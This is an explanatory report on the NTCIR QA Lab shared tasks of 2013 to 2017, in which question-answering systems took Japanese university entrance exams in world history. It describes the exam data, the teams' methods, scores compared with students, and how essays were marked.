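# NTCIR QA Lab: computer systems answering Japanese university entrance exams in world history, 2013–2017

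## What was QA Lab, and what did it ask computers to do?

QA Lab was a research competition in which computer programs answered world-history questions from Japanese university entrance exams. Researchers proposed it in 2013 and ran it three times, in 2014, 2015 and 2017. The name is short for "Question Answering Lab for Entrance Exam". Question answering is the branch of computing that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language, rather than return a list of documents as a search engine does.

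The competition was a shared task. In a shared task, organisers publish a common set of questions and a deadline, research groups build whatever systems they like and submit answers, and the organisers mark all the answers in the same way. If each group tested on its own data, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better system or an easier test.

QA Lab was part of NTCIR (NII Testbeds and Community for Information access Research), a series of workshops that Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) organises. Each round hosts several shared tasks on searching, summarising and extracting information from text, and ends with a conference where the teams compare results.

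### Why entrance exams

By 2013, the standard question in question answering asked for a single fact. *Proposal for NTCIR-11 Pilot task QA Lab* (2013), by Ishioroshi, Itakura and colleagues, uses the height of the Tokyo Skytree as its example. A system of the time handled this question in four steps. It worked out from the question that the answer must be a number, searched a document collection using words from the question, extracted candidate answers from the passages it found, and ranked them, ideally with the correct answer of 634 metres at the top.

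Exam questions do not fit this routine well. They often run to several sentences, some of which are only background. They refer to a passage printed elsewhere on the page. Some need inference, because no book states the answer directly. Ishioroshi and colleagues wanted to address context first and inference in the next round, and hoped teams would jointly build systems from shared modules.

In the 2016 slides *質問応答* ("Question Answering"), Hideyuki Shibuki (渋木), one of the organisers, gave an example from the University of Tokyo's 2009 exam. Candidates had to name the leader of a secret society formed during the French Revolution, after the Jacobin dictatorship fell and a moderate government took over. Its members wanted a more thorough revolution and the abolition of private property, and they planned an armed rising, which failed. The answer is Babeuf. A system that focuses on the keywords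 "French Revolution", "Jacobin" and "leader" will wrongly answer Marat.

Even plain statements of fact can require inference. *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), an issue of the magazine NII Today, illustrates this with two sentences about the Kamakura Shogunate, a medieval Japanese government. The first gives 1192 as its traditional start and 1185 as the date most scholars now prefer. The second places its start in Japan in the 12th century. Anyone who accepts the first must accept the second, a relation researchers call textual entailment. To detect it, a program needs the facts that 1185 falls in the 12th century and that Kamakura is in Japan, and it has to match two different wordings. NTCIR had been running a separate textual entailment task, RITE, since earlier rounds. RITE had already used true-or-false statements from the entrance exams, while QA Lab covered the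 whole exam paper.

There is an obvious objection, which Shibuki raised himself. The field had spent years moving from small closed worlds to questions about anything at all, and a school syllabus is a closed world again. He gave three reasons for going back:

- Exams are full of unsolved problems, such as the use of context, inference, and essays that must meet fairly strict standards.
- Model answers exist, which makes marking easier.
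- Study guides explain how to get to each answer, and a programmer can borrow the method.

The second and third are conveniences. The first is the scientific argument, and it is stronger when combined with a point in Fujita, Kameda and colleagues' *Overview of Todai Robot Project and Evaluation Framework*: the knowledge that an exam requires is limited, and a legitimate solution always exists. If the facts are all in the textbook, a wrong answer should indicate a failure of reading. In practice, missing knowledge could also be the cause, since Shibuki's own team still listed gaps in its knowledge sources among the problems left to solve.

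### The organisers and the Todai Robot Project

Going by the authorship of the official overviews, seven people organised all three rounds. Shibuki and Tatsunori Mori worked at Yokohama National University, Kotaro Sakamoto at Yokohama and NII, and Madoka Ishioroshi at NII. Noriko Kando was at NII and the Graduate University for Advanced Studies, Yoshinobu Kano at Shizuoka University, and Teruko Mitamura at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Kelly Itakura and Di Wang joined them as authors for the first round, and Akira Fujita for the second. Several organisers also competed. *Overview of the NTCIR-11 QA-Lab Task* marks four of the nine teams in the first-round results as including at least one organiser.

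QA Lab is easy to confuse with the Todai Robot Project, another NII project that used some of the same exams ("Todai" is the everyday name of the University of Tokyo). NII began that project in 2011 under the mathematician Noriko Arai. It aimed to score highly on the National Center Test, the nationwide first-stage exam, by 2016 and to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2021. It involved no physical robot. The project worked in Japanese and covered many subjects, including mathematics, physics and English. QA Lab covered only world history, set no pass mark, and provided English translations so that teams from abroad could take part.

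The Todai Robot Project supported part of the organisation of all three QA Lab rounds, as the organisers acknowledge in each overview, and the format of the question files came from the project. Its largest contribution was to QA Lab-2. Shibuki, Sakamoto and colleagues report in *Overview of the NTCIR-12 QA Lab-2 Task* that the project supplied exam data, including mock exams from three private education companies, Yoyogi Seminar, Benesse and Sundai. Teams in the Japanese track also joined the project's own attempt at the newest mock exams in October 2015. QA Lab influenced the project too, since it had teams writing essays before the project took essays up.

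### The exams and their questions

Admission to a Japanese university had two stages at the time. In the first, nearly every school student hoping to enter university sat the National Center Test. Its world-history paper was entirely multiple-choice, with roughly 30 to 40 questions worth 2 or 3 points each, for a maximum of 100. Universities then set their own second-stage exams (also called "secondary exams" in QA Lab papers), which required candidates to write answers. The first two rounds of QA Lab used second-stage papers from five universities (Tokyo, Kyoto, Hokkaido, Waseda and Chuo). These universities keep the points for each question secret, so the organisers could count correct answers but could not calculate a candidate's mark.

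For QA Lab-2 the organisers sorted the questions into four families. The answer to a term question is a name or a short term. Factoid term questions are direct questions. Shibuki's example first explains that the Ilkhanate, the Mongol state in Persia, adopted Islam under Ghazan Khan, and then mentions a history of the Mongol empire from the same period. The answer is the Ilkhanate minister who directed the writing of that history, Rashid al-Din. Slot-filling term questions leave a gap in a text, as in "the Song dynasty minister ____ carried out the New Policies". Shibuki judged slot-filling questions easier than factoid ones when the exam offers a choice of answers, and harder when it does not.

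True-or-false questions dominate the National Center Test, and most of them are relative: the candidate picks the one true (or false) statement from a set. An item from 2009 hangs on a phrase in a passage about Chinese painters and has these four options, abridged here:

1. Ouyang Xiu and Su Shi were leading writers of the Tang dynasty.
2. Yan Zhenqing was a leading calligrapher of the Song dynasty.
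3. Wang Anshi of the Song dynasty carried out reforms under the name of the New Policies.
4. Qin Hui opposed the war party over relations with the Yuan dynasty.

The third is correct. Each of the others pairs a real person with the wrong dynasty, so all the names and most of the words would appear together in a textbook. But a system only has to rank the statement about Wang Anshi above the other three, without deciding whether any of them is true. A ranking is not enough for a true-or-false question, which requires judging each statement on its own. Given only the statements about Wang Anshi and Qin Hui, for instance, a candidate would have to answer that the first is true and the second false.

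The organisers called the third family "unique". It covers anything that needs special handling, such as reading a map, graph or picture, or putting events in chronological order (for example, the opening of the Suez Canal, the Boxer Rebellion and the Russo-Japanese War).

The last family is essays. Simple essays are under 200 Japanese characters. One question, in its English version, asks for a description, "in no more than 30 English words," of "the political situation in Italy" that led to the Italian Wars. Complex essays are longer, and at the University of Tokyo they can reach 600 characters and may have to include set keywords.

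The two stages test different mixes of these skills. In the second half of QA Lab-1, 27 of the 41 National Center Test questions were relative true-or-false items and only one was a plain factoid. Of the 231 second-stage questions, 152 were factoids, 43 were gap-filling questions and 19 were essays. A count of correct answers is therefore a poor measure of performance on the essays, which were few but took the most work.

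### What the teams received

The questions came as XML, a text format in which labels mark the role of each piece of text. In the 2009 item, one label marks the phrase in the passage and another, inside the question, points back to it, so a program could follow the reference without interpreting a printed page. People had added these labels by hand, which spared the systems some of the work a human candidate has to do. NTCIR QA Lab (2015), the task's website, lists the Japanese questions that teams could practise on before QA Lab-2: 225 from the National Center Test and 682 from second-stage exams, including 74 essays.

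As sources of knowledge, teams received:

- four high-school world-history textbooks from two publishers, in Japanese only;
- snapshots of Wikipedia in Japanese and English;
- an ontology of historical events, meaning a structured catalogue that classifies events so that a program can reason about them, in Japanese only.

Teams could add any other material except the exam answers, which were easy to find online. The organisers also provided a complete basic system for each language. Teams could build on one of these baselines instead of starting from scratch, and all teams could compare their scores with the baselines' scores.

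The English track used the same questions in translation, but its systems worked without the textbooks that cover the syllabus and without the ontology. Instead they had a larger portion of Wikipedia, which was not written for the exam. Shibuki, Sakamoto and colleagues converted essay lengths by a rule of thumb of 50 English words for every 100 Japanese characters, according to their conference slides for QA Lab-2 (*Overview of the NTCIR-12 QA Lab-2 Task*). For that round, the model essays used in marking existed only in Japanese. Nobody translated the mock exams either, so English systems never took the papers that allowed a comparison with students. A lower score in English may therefore reflect the materials as much as the system or the language. One team in QA Lab-3 responded to the difference in materials by adding English translations of Japanese data to its sources.

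### Three rounds

The organisers considered adding biology to the second round, but all three rounds stayed with world history. According to *Overview of the NTCIR-13 QA Lab-3 Task*, by Shibuki, Sakamoto and colleagues, the third round narrowed the second-stage exams to the University of Tokyo's and concentrated on essays.

| Round | Test period | Conference | Exams | Teams | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
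| QA Lab-1 (NTCIR-11) | Sept–Nov 2014 | Dec 2014 | National Center Test; second-stage exams of five universities | 9 | 31 |
| QA Lab-2 (NTCIR-12) | Aug–Dec 2015 | June 2016 | The same two kinds, plus mock exams from three companies | 12 | 148 |
| QA Lab-3 (NTCIR-13) | Feb–July 2017 | Dec 2017 | National Center Test; University of Tokyo second-stage exam | 11 | 86 |

A run is one set of answers from one team. Teams could enter several runs for the same exam, often with small variations, so the 148 runs do not represent 148 separate systems. The figures for QA Lab-3 come from the body of the overview, where the runs for each stage (24, 56 and 6) add up to 86. Shibuki and colleagues give 85 submissions from 13 teams in the abstract and do not explain the difference.

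QA Lab-2 offers the best comparison between the systems and people, because many students sat the same mock exams. More than 400,000 took the Benesse multiple-choice paper of June 2015. Shibuki and colleagues report that more than 3,000 students, all aiming for the University of Tokyo, took the Sundai written paper of August 2015, but later slides by Shibuki, Sakamoto and colleagues (*Overview of the NTCIR-13 QA Lab-3 Task*) put the figure at about 10,000. World-history lecturers from the companies marked the systems' answers. The organisers planned another joint contest of this kind for QA Lab-3, but that round's published results cover only past exam papers.

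Japanese schools and exam companies usually report such results as a deviation score, which some English sources call a standard score or T-score. It shows where a mark lies among the marks of everyone who sat the paper:

deviation score = 50 + 10 × (mark − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the marks are spread. On a paper with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, a mark of 55 gives a deviation score of 60, and a mark of 70 gives a deviation score of 70. If the marks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a candidate with a deviation score of 50 is exactly in the middle, one with 60 is ahead of about 84 per cent of the candidates, and one with 70 is ahead of about 98 per cent.

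The score depends on who else took the exam. A 50 on the Sundai paper means doing as well as students who were preparing for the University of Tokyo, which is much harder than scoring 50 on the Benesse paper.

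## How did the systems answer multiple-choice questions, and did they beat students?

In October 2015, systems from five teams took the Benesse multiple-choice mock exam. One scored far above the average student, and the other four scored slightly or well below it. Most QA Lab systems answered multiple-choice questions by searching textbooks or Wikipedia for each option and choosing the one with the most support.

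### From a question to a search

The English baseline, which Carnegie Mellon University supplied, follows this approach in its simplest form. Take the 2009 item described earlier, whose correct option is about Wang Anshi. The underlined phrase in the passage concerns people who excelled in culture and the arts and had passed the Chinese civil-service exam. The question adds that the men in the four options all passed it too, and asks which statement about them is correct. Going by the description that Shibuki and colleagues give in the QA Lab-1 overview, the baseline would proceed as follows:

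1. It reads the XML file and separates the passage, the instruction and the options.
2. It turns each option into an assertion, a sentence that makes sense on its own. The third option already names its subject, so the assertion is roughly "Wang Anshi of the Song dynasty carried out reforms under the name of the New Policies".
3. It uses the assertion as a search query on Wikipedia and records the scores that the search engine gives to the best-matching articles.
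4. It adds up the scores for each option and picks the highest, or the lowest if the question asks for a false statement.

An article on Wang Anshi should match nearly every word of the assertion. But the option that calls Yan Zhenqing a leading calligrapher of the Song dynasty could also score well, even though Yan lived under the Tang. An article about him would match his name and "calligrapher", and it would match the rest if it mentioned the Song anywhere, perhaps as the period of a later admirer. The search engine does not check how the words are related. On the four practice exams, the baseline answered at most 53 of 153 questions correctly, or 35 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for blind guessing among four options.

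Sato and Sakai, in *SLQAL at the NTCIR-13 QA Lab-3 Task* (2017), published the scores that a similar system from Waseda University gave to answer options. For each option, it searched the textbooks sentence by sentence and averaged the scores of the five best sentences. Question 15 of the 2014 exam asked for the false statement. That statement scored 12.93, the highest of the four, so the system rejected it and chose a true statement that had scored 5.92. On seven other questions in the same exam, all of which the system got wrong, the four options scored 4.87, 4.87, 5.83 and 4.87 each time, which suggests that their wording contained almost nothing the search could use.

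Scores like these can still be good enough for a relative true-or-false question. On question 27, the true option scored 6.98 and the next-highest 6.51, so the system answered correctly. An absolute question would need a cut-off above which a statement counts as true, but any cut-off low enough to accept the true statement at 6.98 would also accept the false one at 12.93. Errors also become more likely when a question asks about several statements. If its errors are independent, a system that judges single statements correctly 70 per cent of the time will judge two statements correctly only 49 per cent of the time.

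### Better ways to check a statement

Organiser Yoshinobu Kano's team, KJP, kept word matching but deducted points when a statement's keywords were scattered across the source text. *Solving History Exam by Keyword Distribution* (2014), Kano's paper, describes the system. In a textbook, "Yan Zhenqing" and "calligrapher" would probably appear in the chapter on the Tang, and most mentions of the Song would come later, so the false option should lose points. "Wang Anshi", "Song" and "New Policies" probably appear in the same paragraph.

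The exam suits this method well. Kobayashi, Miyashita and colleagues, in *NUL System at QA Lab-2 Task* (2016), examined 135 true options from real and mock exams. For 134 of them, they found a single paragraph in the textbooks or Wikipedia that contained every name in the option. The wording often differed, though, and 39 of the options gave a vaguer date than the source, such as "15th century" for 1453.

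Their own system, NUL, came from the IT company Nihon Unisys. It combined four programs, or solvers, which used three kinds of evidence:

- **Factual question answering.** Many false options are true sentences with one name changed, such as "Charlemagne defeated the Magyars in the 8th century". The solver hides each name in turn and treats the rest as a question. Asked whom Charlemagne defeated, it ranks the Avars first with a score of 3.2 and the Magyars fifth with 1.1. The difference of 2.1 counts against the option.
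- **Sentence structure.** This solver was NUL's version of textual entailment. It breaks an option and a textbook sentence into predicate, subject, object, time and place, and compares them part by part. A conflict, such as a different country, makes the option look false.
- **Co-occurrence.** Names that belong together should appear together more often than chance would predict.

The measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information (PMI), calculated for two words *a* and *b* as

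PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of sentences that contain *a*, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both *a* and *b*. If each word appears in 1 per cent of sentences, they would appear together by chance in 0.01 per cent. If they appear together in 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is positive.

In a joint press release of November 2015, NII and Nihon Unisys worked through a practice question that asked which of four statements about India's Gupta dynasty was false. The false statement was that Purushapura was the capital. It did not name the dynasty, so the system had to take "Gupta" from the underlined text. The question-answering method then hid "Purushapura" and found Pataliputra instead. The structural comparison found a textbook sentence with Pataliputra in the same position. The co-occurrence method nearly accepted the statement because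 its words often appear together. It rejected the statement only after looking up the dynasty's dates, 320 to 550, in the ontology and finding that Purushapura did not appear with them. Each method divided ten points among the four options. The false statement received one point from each method, for a total of three, while the other options totalled nine each.

Kobayashi and colleagues later ran the final version of each solver on four exams worth 500 points in total. The main co-occurrence solver and the main question-answering solver each scored 287 on their own, the structural solver scored 191, and a second question-answering solver scored 168. Together they scored 318. Combining methods improved the score, but analyzing sentence structure was much weaker on its own than counting and searching. The reruns were not a fully independent test because the team had already studied some of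 the exams.

NUL turned a true statement about the founding of the Indian Empire under Queen Victoria into the question of which country she ruled. The United Kingdom is also a correct answer to that question, which confused both question-answering solvers. Among ten true-or-false questions that all the solvers missed, the most common cause, in four cases, was a name that appeared so often in the sources that finding it there was little help in judging whether the statement was true.

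### Why the shared modules failed

The organisers shared modules that followed the four steps of earlier question-answering systems, from analysing the question to producing the answer. A team with a good search engine could supply just that part and use the organisers' modules for the rest. This had worked in earlier NTCIR tasks, where all the questions had the same form.

Teams built different sequences of steps for different types of exam question, so their systems had few points where another team's module would fit. Fujitsu's FLL, for example, switched between combinations of three solvers, one of which only put events in chronological order. Shibuki and colleagues received few separate modules or intermediate results in QA Lab-1 and concluded that future collaboration should divide the task by type of question, answer or knowledge instead of by processing step.

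QA Lab-2 still invited teams to use one another's intermediate results, and a few did. According to Shibuki and colleagues, Yokohama's team Forst answered 45 of 149 questions correctly with its own system and 43 using input from another team, KitAi. But Tamkang University's IMTKU improved with KitAi's results, from at most 8 correct answers out of 36 to 12.

### QA Lab-1: one clear leader

Each round of QA Lab had two or more test phases with different exam papers. In QA Lab-1, the first exam was worth 97 points, after the organisers dropped a question with a faulty label, and the second was worth 100. DCUMT, from Dublin City University, scored 74 and 72. KJP came second both times, with 57 and 53. The baselines scored between 22 and 33. The Japanese baseline scored 22 and 23, no better than guessing.

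The averages by question type are consistent with the expected difficulty of absolute questions, though there were only four of them:

| Question type | Phase 1: questions | Phase 1: average correct | Phase 2: questions | Phase 2: average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative true-or-false | 23 | 49% | 27 | 41% |
| Slot-filling | 5 | 47% | 4 | 38% |
| Factoid | 5 | 29% | 1 | 43% |
| Absolute true-or-false | 1 | 7% | 3 | 24% |
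| Chronological order | 1 | 13% | 1 | 29% |
| Graphs and other images | 1 | 0% | 5 | 26% |

In a later, larger sample, NUL's final system answered 56 of 75 ordinary relative questions correctly (75 per cent), but only 9 of 17 absolute ones (53 per cent).

Carnegie Mellon also tested whether combining the teams' answers by vote on each question would improve the score. In the first phase, giving each team one vote produced 55 points and counting every run produced 52, both below the scores of KJP and DCUMT. In the second phase, giving DCUMT three votes raised the result to 65. A version that learned each system's weight from the first phase reached 71, one point below DCUMT alone. Voting works best when the systems are similarly good and make different mistakes, but DCUMT was much better than the rest.

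DCUMT's method is less certain than its scores. The organisers received its draft paper on 10 December 2014, in the week of the conference. They found the description of the system unclear and asked for a revision. The overview still listed that revision as pending after it was corrected in July 2015. *The Question Answering System of DCUMT in NTCIR-11 QA Lab* (Okita and Liu, 2014) appears in the proceedings, but it does not indicate whether it is the draft or the revision.

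According to Okita and Liu, the system converted textbook sentences into structured facts. "The Nasrid dynasty built the Alhambra in Granada" becomes the verb "build" with a builder, a place and a building. A question about who built the Alhambra becomes the same structure with the builder left blank, and the system can compare a multiple-choice option directly with the stored facts. The team added hand-written rules for things like the order of dates. They also used word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, to handle words missing from the stored facts. On the second exam paper, the system got 26 of 41 questions right without these additions, and 28 with either the rules or the embeddings.

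This suggests that the structured facts contributed most to the result, although the overview at one point attributes it to deep learning. Categories such as "place" were also broadened or narrowed depending on whether a question had produced several answers or none, but Okita and Liu do not specify whether a person or the program did this. This matters because DCUMT answered 77 per cent of questions correctly in the first phase, the highest rate in any round, and the team did not return for QA Lab-2 or QA Lab-3.

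### QA Lab-2: the comparison with students

Nihon Unisys had also entered QA Lab-1, where its best score was 40. Its researchers had come top in NTCIR's textual entailment task that year and tried the same system on the exam. According to NII and Nihon Unisys's press release, the unmodified system often failed to find the right answer, so the team studied the questions again and built the new methods described above.

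In the second phase of QA Lab-2, the new system scored 76 out of 100 on the Benesse mock exam of June 2015, while the students averaged 45.9. Its deviation score was 66.5, on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the students' marks followed a normal distribution, the system did better than about 95 per cent of them.

The overview of QA Lab-2 lists a different score for the same exam, 121 points, with 43 of 63 questions correct. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that the exam had seven parts worth 175 points, and that NUL answered all seven while students answered only four, worth 100. Students could take one set of parts if their course had started with ancient history and another if it had started with modern history. NUL scored 76 on the ancient-history set and 64 on the modern-history set, and the published comparison uses the 76. Assuming both sets had the same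 mean and standard deviation, 64 would be a deviation score of about 60, ahead of roughly 84 per cent of students. NUL clearly beat the average student either way, but the margin depended on which set was counted.

None of the other four teams matched the average student. The best of them, SML from Nagoya University, scored 78 of the 175 points, or 45 per cent. The best scores for Forst, KSU and KitAi were between 37 and 42 per cent. These percentages are only roughly comparable with the students' mean because students skipped three parts.

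The Todai Robot Project had already beaten the average in world history before NUL, according to the press release. On mock exams from Yoyogi Seminar, it scored 58 in 2013 against a mean of 46.6 (a deviation score of 55.2) and 52 in 2014 against a mean of 40.8 (a deviation score of 56.1). The deviation score rose sharply to 66.5 in 2015, but a different company set that exam and different students took it, so the scores do not measure progress precisely.

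NUL scored lower than 76 on other papers. In the third phase of QA Lab-2, its three runs scored 65, 65 and 68 on the 2011 National Center Test, and between 54 and 60 on the two sets of a Benesse mock exam from September 2014. The overviews do not give students' average scores for the real National Center Test papers, so we cannot tell from the systems' scores whether any of them beat the students who took those papers.

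ISOFT, a team from Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea, got the highest score on a real exam paper in QA Lab-2. Working in English, it answered 28 of 41 questions correctly (68 per cent) on the 1999 paper, but only 13 of 36 (36 per cent) on the 2011 paper. Both results involved manual work, and the organisers specify that in the first phase people had tagged the named entities, such as names of people and places. In their conference slides, Shibuki and colleagues therefore list NUL separately as the best fully automated system in that phase.

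The change of paper may explain part of ISOFT's fall, since the English baseline also dropped, from 34 to 25 per cent. But ISOFT lost far more, and it left seven questions unanswered on the second paper, compared with three on the first. The 2011 paper was not too hard for every English system. KUAS, from National Kaohsiung University of Applied Sciences in Taiwan, answered 21 of the 36 questions correctly and scored 58 points without using the Japanese textbooks.

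### QA Lab-3: fewer teams and no new record

In the essay-focused third round, only three teams attempted the multiple-choice questions in the first phase and four in the second. NUL was no longer among them. Shibuki and colleagues report that no run beat the best result from QA Lab-2.

KSU, from Kyoto Sangyo University, led the first phase and shared the lead with KUAS in the second. *KSU Team's QA System for World History Exams* (Kimura, Tagami and Miyamori, 2017) reports 24 correct answers out of 72 (33 per cent) on the 2012 and 2013 exams, and 16 out of 36 (44 per cent) on the 2014 exam. Waseda's keyword system scored 29, 36 and 23 points on the same three exams, so in 2014 it did about as well as guessing.

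Shibuki and colleagues add that the teams improved on their own results from QA Lab-2, but the published figures do not support this for every exam paper. In QA Lab-2, KSU had answered 49 per cent of the 1999 questions correctly, and KUAS 58 per cent of the 2011 questions. Because the exams differ, the figures do not prove that the systems got worse, but they show no clear progress.

In July 2017 the organisers held a "research run", which, according to Shibuki and colleagues, was meant to measure how far the technology had improved since QA Lab-1 by reusing the 2007, 2011 and 2013 exams. Only KSU and Waseda entered the multiple-choice part, submitting three runs between them, and Waseda did slightly better. Before the research run, Sato and Sakai had tried searching whole paragraphs and taking account of how close together the keywords were, ideas similar to those behind KJP and NUL, but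 neither improved their system.

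## Could the systems write University of Tokyo essays?

The systems produced complete essays, but the essays earned few marks. On the Sundai mock exam of August 2015, the best fully automatic run scored 16 out of 60, just below the students' mean of 17.2, and half of its points came from ten questions asking for terms. Most systems built their essays from textbook sentences, which together rarely formed an explanation.

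### What an essay question asks

In their slides for QA Lab-3, Shibuki and colleagues use a question from the University of Tokyo's 2005 exam as an example. It opens with a long background passage on how wars bring suffering but also prompt efforts towards peace and liberation. According to the passage, the Allies planned a new international order before the Second World War ended, but the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union became linked with local nationalist movements and led to new conflicts. In China, for example, the struggle between Nationalists and Communists intensified during the war against Japan and contributed to the Cold War.

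Candidates then have to explain how events during the Second World War affected the world up to the 1950s. They must use and underline eight terms: Auschwitz, Taiwan, Kim Il-Sung, East Germany, the Atlantic Charter, the Constitution of Japan, the European Economic Community (EEC) and Palestinian refugees.

The difficulty is connecting the terms. For instance, an essay can link Auschwitz to the Palestinian refugees by explaining that the murder of Europe's Jews strengthened support for a Jewish state, and that the war around Israel's founding in 1948 made refugees of hundreds of thousands of Palestinians. A textbook may well cover the two topics in different chapters.

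### From question to essay

Yokohama's team, Forst, released its essay system as open-source software under the name FelisCatusZero. Sakamoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2017), in *FelisCatusZero*, describe how it works:

1. It reads the compulsory keywords, the character limit and the time range from the question file.
2. It searches four textbooks and a glossary for passages that contain any of the keywords.
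3. It extracts sentences from these passages, groups them by keyword and scores them.
4. It builds candidate essays by taking one sentence from each group and sorting them by date.
5. It discards candidates that exceed the character limit and submits the one whose sentences have the highest total score.

For the 2005 question, the result would be eight or so sentences, each about one of the terms.

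The first step drops the request to explain how the war affected later events. Such omissions can take an essay off topic. A question from 2010 asked about the role of the Netherlands and the Dutch in world history, but "Netherlands" was not among the keywords, which included coffee, New York, the Pacific War and the South African War. DGLab, a team from the company Digital Garage, searched for the keywords alone. In *DGLab Question Answering System and Automatic Evaluation Method at NTCIR-13 QA Lab-3*, Jiang translates nine sentences of the resulting essay. They cover the attack on Pearl Harbor and the global spread of hamburger and coffee shops, and only one mentions the Netherlands. For the South African War, the system chose a sentence giving its other name, the Boer War, but not the next sentence in the source, which explained that the British had fought the Dutch Boers over colonization.

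Two teams tried to use more of the question. KSU sorted questions by instruction, such as "summarise" or "compare". For questions about influence, it searched only sentences containing an expression of cause or reason, according to Kimura and colleagues. For QA Lab-3, Forst built a second system that also searched for names in the question text, which the team called implicit keywords. This raised the average Pyramid score (a measure of content, explained below) from 0.022 to 0.095 in the first phase, but left five questions unanswered instead of one.

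The search step loses even more. Sakamoto, Fukuhara and colleagues report in *Utilization of histories by country in question-answering system to solve world history* that 85 per cent of the text in model answers corresponds to something in the textbooks and glossary, so missing knowledge was not the main problem. On two past questions, the keyword search found about two-thirds of the relevant passages. But the system kept only the sentences that contained a keyword, and these included 12 to 13 per cent of the sentences it needed. In 2019 the team added related names to the search, such as the Battle of Waterloo for Napoleon. The share rose to 30 to 32 per cent, but only about one in fifty of the retrieved sentences was useful, and a researcher still had to pick out the themes of each question by hand.

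Differences in wording cause similar losses on short essays. One mock question asked about agriculture and industry in the Yangtze basin under the Ming dynasty. The best textbook sentence described cotton cloth, raw silk and mulberry growing without using the words "agriculture" or "industry". Takada, Imagawa and colleagues found in *SML Question-Answering System for World History Essay and Multiple-choice Exams* that their system gave the sentence a low score for this reason.

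Choosing one sentence per keyword and sorting the sentences by date then breaks up the argument. In the 2005 question, sentences about Japan's constitution and Kim Il-Sung could easily fall between Auschwitz and the Palestinian refugees. This happened in FelisCatusZero's answer to another question, which asked how transport and communications had encouraged colonization and nationalism. The system correctly linked the Suez Canal to the great powers' advance into Africa, but described who had won the contract for the Baghdad Railway and how little of the line had opened, whereas the model answer presented the railway as part of Germany's advance into the Middle East.

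Forst also tried compressing sentences, because many were too long for the short essays, which mostly had limits of 30 to 90 characters. The program divided a sentence into propositions, each consisting of a verb and the phrases attached to it, and deleted some of them. A sentence with three propositions produced six shorter versions. Sakamoto, Ishioroshi and colleagues, in *Forst*, report that this reduced the number of unanswered short questions on the second-stage exams from 7 to 3 out of 21. Compression hardly changed the automatic scores for long essays, partly because the highest-ranked sentences were often versions of the same original. It can also remove the part of a sentence that gives a cause, leaving only the fact.

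### How to mark an essay

The most direct way to evaluate the essays is to have a history teacher mark them, but according to Jiang, one teacher took about a month to mark 46 essays and charged roughly 500,000 yen (4,500 US dollars). The organisers therefore compared human marks with two automatic or partly automatic scores.

ROUGE counts how much of an expert's reference essay reappears in the system's essay. In its basic form, it is

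ROUGE-N = (N-word sequences in the reference that also appear in the essay) / (all N-word sequences in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose the reference is "Nazi defeat led to the division of Germany". The sentence "The division of Germany led to Nazi defeat" reverses cause and effect, but it contains all eight words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 1. Five of the seven word pairs also match, which gives a ROUGE-2 score of 0.71. The correct sentence "Germany was split because Hitler lost" shares only one word with the reference and scores 0.125 on ROUGE-1 and 0 on ROUGE-2.

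The Pyramid method counts content instead of words. For each long question, three experts wrote reference essays. The organisers broke these down into nuggets, units of content that an answer should include, and three experts each gave every nugget a weight of up to 3. The score is the sum of the weights of the nuggets that the essay contains:

Pyramid score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight of nugget i, and xᵢ is 1 if the essay contains it and 0 if not. In the invented example, the nuggets might be that Germany was defeated (weight 3), that it was divided (4) and that the defeat led to the division (8). The reversed sentence would score 7 and the correct paraphrase 15. But if nobody had listed the causal link as a nugget, both would score 7. A person also has to decide whether each nugget is present. In QA Lab-3, the participating teams did this themselves.

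Neither score deducts points for false statements or poor structure, and this can influence how teams build their systems. Matsumoto, Ciannella and colleagues (2017), in *Wikipedia Based Essay Question Answering System for University Entrance Examination*, compared two ways of arranging sentences for Carnegie Mellon's English system, one aimed at coherence and the other at covering varied content. The second had the higher ROUGE-2 score, 0.396 against at most 0.358, and the team noted that the metric did not measure coherence.

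### The mock exams of 2015 and 2016

The Sundai exam was worth 60 points, with 26 for a long essay on how forms of state developed in Western Europe and Asia, 24 for five short essays, and 10 for ten term questions. NII's *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), a press release on the Todai Robot Project's results, reports that 3,488 of the 12,334 candidates took world history. The organisers' two conflicting student counts probably refer to these two groups.

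Only Forst and SML entered, with five runs each. The table shows the students' mean and five of the ten runs. The essay marks are the total minus one point for each correct term.

| | Essays (out of 50) | Terms (out of 10) | Total (out of 60) | Average ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' mean | 10.8 | 6.4 | 17.2 | – |
| Forst, run 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.256 |
| SML, run 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.407 |
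| SML, run 3 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 0.401 |
| Forst, run 4 (manual help) | 13 | 8 | 21 | 0.354 |
| Forst, run 5 (manual help) | 22 | 8 | 30 | 0.406 |

The best automatic run scored higher than the average student on term questions but not on essays. Shibuki and colleagues explain that the run that scored 30 points involved many manual interventions, including writing sentences, so it does not show what the software could do alone. The QA Lab-3 slides nevertheless summarise the result as "Average+". Only the runs that scored 21 and 30 points fit that description, and both had manual help.

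The project's official score was 21, with a deviation score of 54.1. Forst's fourth run had the same total and term result, so it was probably the same set of answers, although NII's notes on manual corrections that year mention only mathematics and physics. NII's figures imply a standard deviation of about 9.3 points, which would give the automatic run a deviation score of about 49 and the 30-point run about 64.

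The Sundai results also show that ROUGE can be misleading. SML's first run had a much higher ROUGE-1 score than Forst's first run but received six fewer marks, although their results on terms were equal. Forst's fifth run had almost the same ROUGE-1 score as SML's first run but received three times as many marks. Averaging may explain part of the mismatch, because the long essay was worth more than half of the essay marks but was only one of the six essays in the ROUGE average. Forst's first run scored 0.541 on the long essay and 0.204 on the short ones.

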